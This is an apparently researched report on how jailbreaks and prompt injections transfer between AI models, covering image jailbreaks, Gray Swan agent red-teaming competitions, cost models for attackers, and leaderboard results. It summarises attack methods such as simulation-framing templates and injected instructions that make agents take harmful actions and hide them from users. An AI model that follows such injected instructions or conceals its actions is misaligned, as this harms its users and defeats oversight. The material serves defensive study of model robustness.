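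Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image jailbreaks may transfer poorly because there are so many possible images. A text suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions. A 512 × 512 image in three colors has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million, enough for one image to exploit a different quirk in each of eight models. This would explain why optimizing an image against more models at once didn't improve transfer. But attacks do transfer between image classifiers, which also accept a huge number of possible images, so that number can't be the whole explanation.

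### Two networks in rotated coordinates

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proposes that an attack on an input two models share can transfer between them, but an attack on one model's internal representation will not transfer unless the other model's representation is aligned with it. The proof uses the pair of networks described earlier, which compute the same function even though one network's internal representation is a rotated version of the other's.

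Suppose the first network represents an input as (1, 3) and multiplies this by the weights (2, 0), which gives an output of 2. In the second network, the representation and weights are both rotated by 90 degrees, to (−3, 1) and (0, 2), and the output is also 2. If an attacker adds (1, 0) directly to each network's representation, the first network's output rises to 4, but the second's stays at 2.

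The fraction of the attack's effect that survives on the second network, R, is the cosine of the angle between the first network's weights and their rotated version. If the rotation is random, the rotated weights point in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. For a representation with H dimensions, the squares of that vector's H coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/H. Each coordinate is also as likely to be negative as positive. This gives

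E[R] = 0, Var(R) = 1/H, E|R| ≈ √(2 / πH)

Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have 4,096 dimensions. At that width, the expected transfer is zero, and the average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, is about 1.2% of the effect on the source. Half the time, the attack pushes the second network's output in the wrong direction. The proof also bounds the chance that at least a fraction t survives in either direction:

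P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t² / 2)

For a tenth of the effect, this is less than three in a billion.

Real networks don't differ by a random rotation. Fine-tuned copies of one model have nearly the same coordinates, while models from different developers differ in much more than coordinates. The proof shows only that identical behavior doesn't guarantee that internal attacks will transfer.

### Tests on classifiers and language models

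*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* first tested ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. It looked for a single alteration that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. Alterations to the pixels worked on the other networks about as often as on the attacked network, or slightly less often. Alterations to the attacked network's internal activations rarely worked on the others. The exceptions were mostly at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. Attacking up to seven networks together made no apparent difference.

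However, the test was easy for the pixel attacks because it allowed large changes to the image. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest perturbation budget, 0.25, was about eight times the common budget of 8/255.

The next test used soft prompts, which replace token embeddings. The researchers grouped eight language models by width (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions) so that a soft prompt made for one model would fit the others in its group. Soft prompts rarely made another model's answers more harmful. However, the method was unstable and some soft prompts had little effect even on the model they were made for, which weakens this evidence.

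Soft prompts did transfer among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, often working as well on the target as on the source. The average cosine between two versions' activations for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. CKA, the similarity score that Klause and Bunzel used, separated the two groups less well, because some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99. Like Angell and colleagues' nearest-neighbor score, CKA ignores rotations, so it can be high for models whose coordinates don't line up.

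Fine-tuned versions of one model are alike in almost every respect, so their shared coordinates may not be the only reason soft prompts transfer between them. A more direct test would be to rotate the internal representation of one version without changing its outputs, then try the same soft prompts again.

### Images as attacks on a representation

To compare images with text, the researchers optimized text suffixes against pairs of Prismatic models and tested each suffix on the other 14 models in a set of 16. The same suffix could succeed 100% of the time on one target and never on another. Success tended to be higher when the target had the same language model as the source models, and the vision encoder hardly mattered. Text jailbreaks can therefore transfer within a family of models where image jailbreaks had not. However, the prompts contained no images, so the test effectively covered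 only the language models.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* explains the contrast by treating text as the real input of an adapter-based model. All the language models were trained on vast amounts of text, and a suffix reaches each of them as the same characters. An image reaches the language model only as the projector's output, which acts much like a soft prompt, and each projector has learned its own way of converting images. The researchers compared projector outputs for 100 ordinary images and found that no two of the models they could compare produced similar outputs.

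They also skipped the vision encoder and projector, optimizing what the projector would normally output directly against the language model, and these attacks transferred. Soft prompts enter a language model at the same point but mostly failed to transfer, so the success here probably depended on the targets' language models having a common origin.

This evidence, together with the failure of jailbreaks to transfer between one-stage and two-stage models, makes the projector a likely cause. But the proof doesn't strictly apply to images, because both models take the same pixels as input. If two vision-language models computed the same function, every image jailbreak would transfer between them, so the failures mean that the models respond differently to at least some images. Their training makes them treat ordinary photographs alike, but does little to make them treat optimized, noise-like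 images alike.

### Models trained on text and images together

Some models, such as Meta's Chameleon, have no projector. Meta trained the Chameleon models on text and images together from the start, and they convert each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) made jailbreak images against the 7-billion-parameter version and tested them with 80 new requests. The best images jailbroke that model on 72.5% of the requests.

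| Attack made against Chameleon-7B | Success on Chameleon-30B | Success on LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.8% |
| Best image | 0% | 10.0% |
| Best text suffix | 6.3% | 41.3% |

On LLaVA-1.6, an adapter-based model, the best image jailbreak worked on only one more request than using no attack did. Text suffixes did better, but inconsistently, and one succeeded only 7.5% of the time.

The failure on Chameleon-30B is hard to interpret because that model refused 98.8% of the requests without any attack, and Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. The images also had a weakness. Converting an image into tokens blocks the gradient, so Rando and colleagues used a smooth approximation of this step to make the attack. In a test with a separate image for each request, images made with one version of the approximation worked 70% of the time with it in place but never when Chameleon-7B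 processed them normally, so they were unlikely to transfer to other models. With the other version, success fell only from 71.3% to 47.5%, so the failure of those images to transfer is better evidence.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* suggests that the two Chameleon models also represent images too differently for attacks to transfer, but its experiments didn't include any models that, like Chameleon, turn images into tokens. If both Chameleon models use the same image vocabulary, they share image tokens as inputs just as they share words, and the paper's theory would predict at least some transfer. Results from Chameleon-30B can't show which explanation is right, because the model refuses too often.

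### Images that transfer to closed models

Attackers have had much more success making models misdescribe images. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) altered images so that three open vision encoders would represent them like a different, chosen image. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The variant that most closely matched the whole image to the chosen one on the three encoders transferred worst, another sign that attacks can overfit the models used to create them.

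Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to features that all these models need to recognize the main objects in an image. This fits the projector explanation, because every projector has to preserve what an image depicts for its model to describe ordinary photographs. But a jailbreak image may depend on patterns that training doesn't require different models to process in the same way.

Even so, some images that break refusals now transfer. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, made a single image against Qwen2-VL-7B and restricted it so it couldn't depend on exact pixel values. Their attack also rewords each request to encourage compliance. The table gives success rates on four other open models for one set of harmful requests.

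| Target | No attack | Rewording only | Rewording and unrestricted image | Rewording and restricted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 80.0% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 9.4% | 30.0% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the rewording accounted for almost all of the attack's success, but on the other three models the restricted image made a large difference. The unrestricted image helped much less, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' suggestion that transfer would require tighter limits on the image.

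On three small closed models (GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), the average success rate rose from 20% without an attack to 32% with one. Part of this gain may come from the rewording. The test also left out the most harmful requests.

The restricted images developed letter-like patterns, while the unrestricted ones had no visible structure. Cui and colleagues propose that these patterns transfer because developers commonly train vision-language models to read text in images. If so, the attack works through a shared ability, much as Li and colleagues' attack works through object recognition.

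*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) reports higher transfer rates on newer models. Images made against Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 79% on Gemma 3 12B, compared with about 5% for plain requests on each. On closed models, the rates were 42% for GPT-5.6 and 47% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for an older attack that puts the harmful text in the image.

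These rates don't measure transfer alone, because the method trains small classifiers on each target's responses to earlier jailbreak images and uses them to guide new ones. FORCE, another attack, doesn't appear to use the targets' responses and reached 66% and 75% on the two open targets. Its results are therefore better evidence that image jailbreaks can transfer between separately developed models.

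Zhang and colleagues also found a curved path between two images that jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B, and all 21 points they tested along it worked. Many different images can therefore jailbreak a source model, and an ordinary search does not favor those that would also work on another model. Methods that restrict the image or use information about the target model can favor images that transfer.

Model design may matter too, but its effect can't be separated from the effect of the attack in these studies. The failures of 2024 came mostly from adapter-based models with simple image training, while the later successes involved both newer models and better attacks. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, most of the largest commercial models process text and images jointly. If the closed targets work this way, a difference in design alone doesn't prevent transfer, at least for attacks that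 exploit object recognition or reading.

A transfer rate near zero can therefore reflect the type of attack as much as the models. The two rotated networks compute the same function, yet an attack on the first network's internal representation has almost no effect on the second. Schaeffer and colleagues' models didn't compute identical functions, but every model they attacked could be jailbroken by an image made for it. The near-zero transfer rates don't measure this shared weakness.

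## Red-teaming competitions on deployed models

Outside researchers can compare closed commercial models by which attacks work on them, even though they can't see the models' internal activations. In a red-teaming competition, people win prizes for making models break their rules, and the organizers can then rerun the successful attacks on other models. Two large competitions have tested AI agents, which are language models that use tools for tasks such as reading email, editing code or making purchases.

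### The 2025 competition

The security company Gray Swan ran the first competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers as sponsors. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent a job and a set of rules, and participants had to make it misbehave in a particular way. In one scenario, the agent worked as a medical clerk, and the goal was to make it disclose another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could message the agent directly or use prompt injection, which meant planting instructions in something it read. Prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages.

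To measure transfer, the researchers used a stricter judge to remove doubtful successes, then chose up to five of the remaining attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The total was 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840, so the attacks must have been spread about evenly across most models. The researchers reran them on 19 models, including two that participants had never attacked, Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and o4-mini (April 2025).

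Attacks that worked on robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), tended to work on weaker ones too. Some models, such as o3-mini (January 2025) and Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), were vulnerable to attacks from almost every source model. Attacks also transferred well between models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025). In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks transferred between models.

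The researchers inferred that the models share underlying vulnerabilities, which creates a risk of "correlated failures across different AI systems". The risk is real for deliberate attacks. Only about 3% of all attempts in the competition succeeded, so an attack that had worked on one model was much more likely than an ordinary attempt to work on another. But this could be because some attacks are stronger than others. High transfer between models from the same company is more specific evidence of a shared weakness, although the researchers didn't correct it for attack strength or for how easily each target failed.

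Two details of the method could also have affected the transfer rates. First, when an attack took several messages, the target model received the earlier conversation, including the source model's replies, and only had to continue it. A model may be more willing to break a rule if the assistant already seems to have gone along with the user. Second, the judges made mistakes. In one scenario, participants had to make an agent speak French against its rules, and someone passed by having it repeat "week-end" 100 times. That would work on almost any model without exposing a weakness, so the researchers needed a stricter judge.

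### The 2026 study of prompt injection

The second competition, which Gray Swan held in late 2025, allowed only indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never addresses the model as its user. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tools such as email, 15 writing code, and 8 operating a computer through its screen.

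Participants controlled one passage in something the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to make the agent take. In nearly all scenarios, the agent also had to hide the action from its user. A program usually checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's final answer. These conditions favored the attackers, who would rarely know so much about the conversation in real life. The researchers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters, so the results apply more to the models themselves than to finished products.

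Attack success rates for the 13 models, all released in 2025, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (November) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (March). Part of the difference comes from what the models told their users. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for its final answer in about half of those cases. Opus carried it out in about 2% of attempts and met the conditions in about a quarter of those. Gemini was therefore about 17 times as vulnerable as Opus by overall success rate, but about eight times as vulnerable by actions alone.

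For the transfer test, Dziemian and colleagues chose up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on each of the 13 original models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that doesn't reason before answering, except that four models that can't process images received only 2,449 of the attacks. The table shows seven of the 15 targets.

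| Target | Released | Attacks recorded on it in the competition and rerun | Share of all rerun attacks that worked on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | September 2025 | 276 | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | April 2025 | 315 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 344 | 45% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | None | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 211 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | None | 16% |
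| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 44 | 2.5% |

The last column includes attacks rerun on the model they had originally broken, which matters most for Opus. Opus's 2.5% represents about 67 successes. At least half of the 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus worked on it again, so at least 22 of the 67 weren't transfers. Attacks from the other models therefore worked on Opus at most about 1.7% of the time.

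In the other direction, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. Those that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) worked 12–69% of the time on other models. Attacks that had broken GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 2025) and Grok 4 (July 2025) worked only 1–5% of the time on Opus, but more than 10% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked 0% of the time on Opus and 1% on Sonnet, but 25–64% on more vulnerable models.

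Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions to get past strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for weaker models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, says only that some attacks may exploit such shared weaknesses, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Dziemian (2026) goes further in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, arguing that an attacker who can compromise the most robust model can probably compromise all of them. That may be true of an attacker with several attacks to choose from, but on at least one model, more than half of the attacks transferred from Opus failed.

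### Why attacks transfer mostly one way

A large asymmetry is what anyone should expect when one model is much more robust than another. Suppose the same attacks are tried on models A and B, and let a be the share that break A, b the share that break B, and j the share that break both. The transfer rate from A to B is j/a, and the rate from B to A is j/b. Dividing the first by the second gives

(j/a) / (j/b) = b/a

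The overlap, j, cancels out of the ratio between the two transfer rates. If 0.5% of attacks break A and 8.5% break B, transfer from A to B is 17 times as high as transfer from B to A, as long as at least one attack breaks both. If failures are independent, the rates are 8.5% and 0.5%. If every attack that breaks A also breaks B, they are 100% and 5.9%.

The asymmetry alone is therefore not evidence that attacks on robust models exploit a deeper weakness. The calculation is only approximate for the competition, because participants didn't try the same attacks on every model. But the rates do show that Opus's failures overlap with those of other models far more than chance would predict. Attacks that succeeded against Opus worked at least 44% of the time on other models, while ordinary attempts worked only 8.5% of the time on even the most vulnerable model.

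This overlap could arise because some attacks are stronger than others, even if no pair of models shares a weakness that other models lack. In the hypothetical example below, 100 of the 10,000 attempts use a strong attack.

| | Attempts | Broke the robust model | Broke the weak model | Broke both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 100 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Ordinary attacks | 9,900 | 0 | 540 | 0 |
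| All | 10,000 | 50 | 600 | 30 |

Strong attacks break the robust model half the time, whether or not they break the weak one, so 30 of the 60 that break the weak model break both. Ordinary attacks never break the robust model. Over all attempts, 30 attacks break both models, compared with three expected by chance. Of the attacks that break the robust model, 60% also break the weak one, but only 5% transfer the other way. Transfer from the robust model is higher because only strong attacks break it, and strong attacks work on most models.

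The choice of scenario can have the same effect. Participants broke Opus in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, but broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attacks that broke Opus therefore come mostly from scenarios where even the most robust model can fail, and other models probably fail more often in those scenarios too.

An earlier test suggests that scenarios vary a lot in difficulty. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that attacks from another Gray Swan benchmark broke Opus 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of 100 would succeed 99% of the time. The shortfall at 100 suggests that Opus resisted nearly all the attacks in some scenarios. It would therefore be fairer to compare transfer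 rates for attacks from different sources within the same scenario.

The matrix contains a hint of a weakness specific to Claude models. Apart from Opus's own attacks, only those from Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus more than 10% of the time. However, Sonnet was also the second most robust model, so its attacks may have been stronger. Attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), the third most robust, did not pass 10%. Comparing attacks from Sonnet with attacks from GPT-5 on several targets could separate these explanations. If Sonnet's attacks work three times as often as GPT-5's on both Opus and Grok 4, they are probably stronger in general. If their advantage is much larger on Opus, the two Claude models probably share a weakness that Grok lacks.

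### The missing failures

A full correction for chance, such as the odds ratio, also requires data on attacks that failed on the source model. The 2,679 attacks include some of these, since an attack that broke Qwen may have failed on GPT-5. But each one broke at least one model during the competition, so the set excludes attacks that failed on every model.

Leaving out attacks that broke no model can badly distort the result. Suppose two unrelated models each fail under 100 of 1,000 attacks. By chance, about ten attacks would break both models, 90 only the first, 90 only the second, and 810 neither. If an experimenter keeps only the 190 successful attacks, every remaining attack that failed on the first model broke the second, so the models' failures look negatively correlated even though they are independent. The distortion should be smaller with 13 models, but the successes alone aren't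 enough to determine its size.

Researchers could partly avoid the problem by using attacks from a third model. For example, they could take the 182 attacks from Grok 4 and check whether those that break GPT-5 are also more likely to break Sonnet. These attacks can break both models, only one or neither, so researchers could count all four outcomes. The findings would apply only to attacks good enough to break Grok 4. The analysis would also require the result of each attack on each model, but the published matrix gives only a percentage for each source and target. The UK and US government institutes have the full competition data and could do this analysis.

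A better solution would be to rerun a random sample of the roughly 263,000 attempts that didn't count as successes. The researchers would have to judge them afresh, because participants saw the agent's response first and submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging. Many of the others were probably rough drafts. Comparing finished attacks with rough drafts would again confuse attack quality with shared weakness, so the sample would also need to account for quality.

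### Reused ideas and failed reruns

In these competitions, the "source" of an attack is the model on which it was recorded as a success, which may not be the model the participant developed it on. Participants could switch between models at any time. Suppose someone writes an attack that works on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then succeeds with it on Opus. If the researchers select the success on Opus, the rerun on Gemini counts as transfer from Opus to Gemini, even though the attack was written for Gemini. The researchers removed exact duplicates only within the same combination of model and scenario, so identical text could count as an attack from both models.

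Participants can more easily develop an attack on a model that often fails and then try it on a more robust one. If they do, the attacks recorded on robust models would include many that had already worked elsewhere, which would raise those attacks' transfer rates. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants who adapted successful strategies may have inflated transfer. Successes on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 (August 2025) rose sharply when participants discovered attacks that worked widely, which suggests that reuse was common.

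OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) joined the 2025 competition late, when participants already knew which attacks worked on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that this may have raised the success rate on o3. Its late entry could also help explain why attacks that worked on o3 transferred unusually well.

The attacks are also not fully independent. In the second competition, the 50 most active participants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for about 88% of the activity. Only 44 attacks came from Opus, so each of their transfer rates would be uncertain by up to about 15 percentage points even if every attack were a separate idea, and by more if several are variants of one idea.

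Failed reruns have the opposite effect. Many attacks failed when repeated on the same model. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, a rate similar to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL. Some of the original successes were probably lucky. If participants try 100 attacks that each work 90% of the time and 400 that each work 10% of the time, about 90 from the first group and 40 from the second will succeed. When those 130 are rerun, about 85 will work again (81 from the first group and 4 from the second), or 65%.

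These lucky successes lower the measured transfer rates. Dividing by the rerun rate would roughly correct for this, but an attack may work more reliably on a weaker target than on its source model. Dziemian and colleagues considered repeated runs impractical at this scale but recommend them for future work.

### Near-identical templates

Some attacks worked on many models with only a few words changed. To find them, Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to convert each successful attack into a 768-number vector representing its meaning. They linked any two attacks whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8, then looked for linked groups that covered at least three scenarios.

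The largest of the five groups contained 63 attacks and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios. All 63 used a template that presents the agent's surroundings as a simulation and the attacker's instructions as its controls. The other four groups each contained six to 19 attacks and covered three to eight scenarios.

The researchers concluded that the models share weaknesses, perhaps because developers train them to follow instructions in similar ways. The largest group is good evidence that such a weakness exists, since one idea broke models from several companies in very different jobs. But it is poor evidence of how common the weakness is, because a single participant wrote all 63 attacks and the count leaves out that person's failures. The remaining four models may have resisted the template, or the participant may never have tried it on them. Three of the other groups also each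 came from one participant. The fifth came from nine people and covered nine models but only three scenarios, so several people may have thought of the same idea independently or known it from earlier attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested one attack template across scenarios. It worked in 45–58% of scenarios on three Gemini models from 2024 and early 2025, and in 33% on both Cohere's Command-R (March 2024) and Llama 3.3 70B. The rates may be higher on the Gemini models because Google's models share a weakness or because these models were easier to attack in general, and one template isn't enough to tell which.

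### Later rounds

Gray Swan has turned the second competition into a series. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes in which people attack agents as companies actually deploy them.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on testing before release, includes results from the first 2026 round. The round had 28 new scenarios, and the test used 1,130 attacks selected because they transferred well. Given 15 attempts, these attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time on Opus 5, 16.5% on Meta's Muse Spark (2026) and 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026). Selecting attacks this way makes the test harder, which helps to rank robust models, but it means the set can't be used to estimate how often attacks transfer. Anthropic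 also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) isn't comparable, because participants developed the attacks against that model.

The source model can affect comparisons between targets even when a program writes the attacks. Reflection tested its model Beam (November 2026) with an automated attacker from Gray Swan. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions against using the results to compare models, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude models. A low success rate on another model could mean the model is robust, or that attacks learned on Claude don't work well on it.

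Known attacks also become less useful as developers release new models. In 2025, the 4,700 attacks from the first competition broke most of the 19 models in nearly every scenario within 10–100 attempts. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped using that set because its models had resisted almost all the attacks for several releases. Newer models may still have the same weaknesses as older ones. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks recorded on their own models in the second competition so they can train defenses, and a model trained to refuse known attacks may still fail against new attacks that exploit the same weakness.

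## The same exploit or the same method of attack

A model that refuses every known attack may still fail against a new one made with the same technique. A transfer rate doesn't measure this weakness, because it covers only exploit transfer, which is whether a finished attack works on a second model. Method susceptibility means that the same technique produces working attacks on both models when run separately on each.

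An attacker whose exploit transfers between models can break many systems with almost no further work. If the models are only vulnerable to the same method, the attacker has to repeat the work for each one, but a developer who blocks one attack still leaves the model vulnerable to the method.

### Four combinations

Some pairs of models are vulnerable to both the same exploit and the same method of attack. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that someone had written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every harmful request. It pretended that normal restrictions were off, and a new attack built on a similar pretense worked 99.6% of the time.

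Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks are the clearest case of models being vulnerable to the same method but not to the same exploit. The method broke every vision-language model they attacked, but almost none of the images worked on a second model. The linear and quadratic classifiers on Tramèr and colleagues' modified digits were a simpler case.

An attack can also work on a model where attackers can't run the method that produced it. In Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment, gradient-based attacks made on other models easily fooled random forests, which have no gradients. Zou and colleagues' suffixes, also found using gradients, worked on GPT-3.5, whose gradients only OpenAI could calculate. A method's failure on one model therefore doesn't prove that the model is safe from attacks the method produces on others.

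Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 share almost no exploits or methods of attack. In FAR.AI's July test, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on both models. Their technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that hundreds of the attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok and none were for Fable 5.

It can be hard to tell an exploit from a method. The simulation template that broke nine models in Gray Swan's competition needed only a few words changed for each new task, so it could count as one exploit or as a method that takes very little effort to apply. Experimenters should decide before testing how much editing makes an attack new.

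### What each combination costs an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to break models A, B and C. Making a working attack costs $100 for A, $300 for B and $15,000 for C, if the method works on that model. Trying a finished attack on another model costs $10. After the first attacks, all three developers block those attacks, and A's developer also makes A resistant to the method.

| Do exploits transfer? | Does the method work on B and C? | Cost of breaking all three | Cost of breaking B and C after the fixes |
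|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | $120 | $310 |
| No | Yes | $15,400 | $15,300 |
| Yes | No | $120 | The method no longer works |
| No | No | Only A breaks, for $100 | The method never worked |

If exploits transfer, C's much better safeguards add only $10 to the attacker's costs, because the attacker does the expensive part on A. In the third row, the attacker can make exploits only on A, so fixing A also protects B and C. That protection disappears if A is an open model that people have already downloaded. As Struppek and colleagues point out, a developer can't patch released copies, and an attacker could keep using an old copy as the source.

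Transfer doesn't have to be reliable to be worth using. If a share t of the attacks made on A also work on C, the attacker makes and tries 1/t of them on average, at a total cost of

$110 / t

At a transfer rate of 2%, the indirect route costs $5,500, about a third of the cost of attacking C directly. The two routes cost the same at a transfer rate of about 0.7%. Even some of the low transfer rates to Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's second competition could make the indirect route cheaper. But the formula assumes that each attack has an independent chance of working. If the 2% that transfer are all versions of one idea, an attacker who never thinks of it will keep failing.

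### Finding one mistake and repeating it

Attack success rates are usually measured over many different inputs, but an attacker who finds one input that works can send it again. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, gives the example of a classifier that gets 2% of ordinary images wrong. An attacker with 10,000 tries shows it ordinary images until it makes a mistake, which takes 50 tries on average, and then repeats that image. If the first mistake comes on the 50th try, the classifier gets 49 answers right and 9,951 wrong, an error rate of 99.51%.

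If r is the ordinary error rate and m the number of tries, the error rate under this attack is approximately

1 − 1/(r · m)

Keeping it down to 5% over 10,000 tries would require a classifier that gets no more than about one ordinary image in 10,000 wrong. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it usually leaves the ordinary error rate unchanged or raises it. Randomizing the classifier's answers helps only a little, because if its most likely answer to an image is wrong, it will get that image wrong more than half the time, however often the attacker repeats it.

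Exploit transfer lets an attacker search for a working exploit somewhere safer than the target system. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder who wears patterned glasses to fool the face recognition system at a guarded entrance. Returning repeatedly to try different glasses would likely get the intruder arrested, but an intruder who can find a working pair on a similar system at home needs to visit the entrance only once.

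A simple defense is for the classifier to store every input and decline to answer if one is repeated. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the error rate falls back to 2% or less. This stops the attacker from reusing an exploit, but not from using the same method to find others. An attacker with a copy of the model could collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance, or might get past the defense by changing each image slightly. Goodfellow meant the defense only as an illustration, and argued more generally for models that keep changing after release. Such changes would make old exploits unreliable, but if the method still worked on every new version, the attacker would only have to repeat the search more often.

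### Four models under identical conditions

FAR.AI's test is a good measure of how susceptible models are to one method, combining known jailbreak techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed 500 more. None of the attacks was tailored to a particular model. The table counts the attacks that were universal in at least one of five domains.

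| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The estimated costs differ more than a hundredfold, but the $14,000 is a lower bound that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. The bound is based on the largest share of attacks that could plausibly work given the test results. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, for example, the true share is probably below about three in 1,000. Testing twice as many attacks without success would roughly double the bound.

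The result also applies only to ready-made attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the target's answers, which take more resources but can work better on robust models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks, so the model is not safe from every method.

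Susceptibility also varied by domain. None of the 1,500 attacks was universal for Grok 4.5 in biology, although many were in the other four domains. Because the random attacks combined techniques independently, Timm and colleagues could compare success rates with and without each technique. Some techniques raised the success rate on both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped only in some cases. So the two models are susceptible to some of the same techniques, but not equally to all of them.

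The published totals also contain some information about exploit transfer. Of the 500 expert attacks, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 for Gemini. These add up to 616, so at least 116 attacks must have worked on both models, and at most 231 did. Between 30% and 60% of the attacks that broke Grok therefore also broke Gemini, and between 50% and 100% transferred the other way. (An attack may have been universal for Grok in one domain and for Gemini in another.)

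So an attacker could reuse many exploits, but it isn't clear that Grok and Gemini share more weaknesses than chance would produce. If their failures were independent, about 178 attacks would work on both, which is near the middle of the possible range. Timm and colleagues could settle this from their own records, because they first screened every attack on every model with the same 40 requests.

### Attacks that adapt to each model

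Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco. They sent every model the same 2,006 single prompts and also held conversations in which the attacker could respond to each model's answers. The single prompts test whether the same exploit works on different models, while the conversations test whether the same method of attack does. Cisco sells AI security products, and its team chose the prompts and defined success, so the differences between models are more informative than the success rates themselves.

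| Model | Success with fixed prompts | Success in adaptive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 64% | 29% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |

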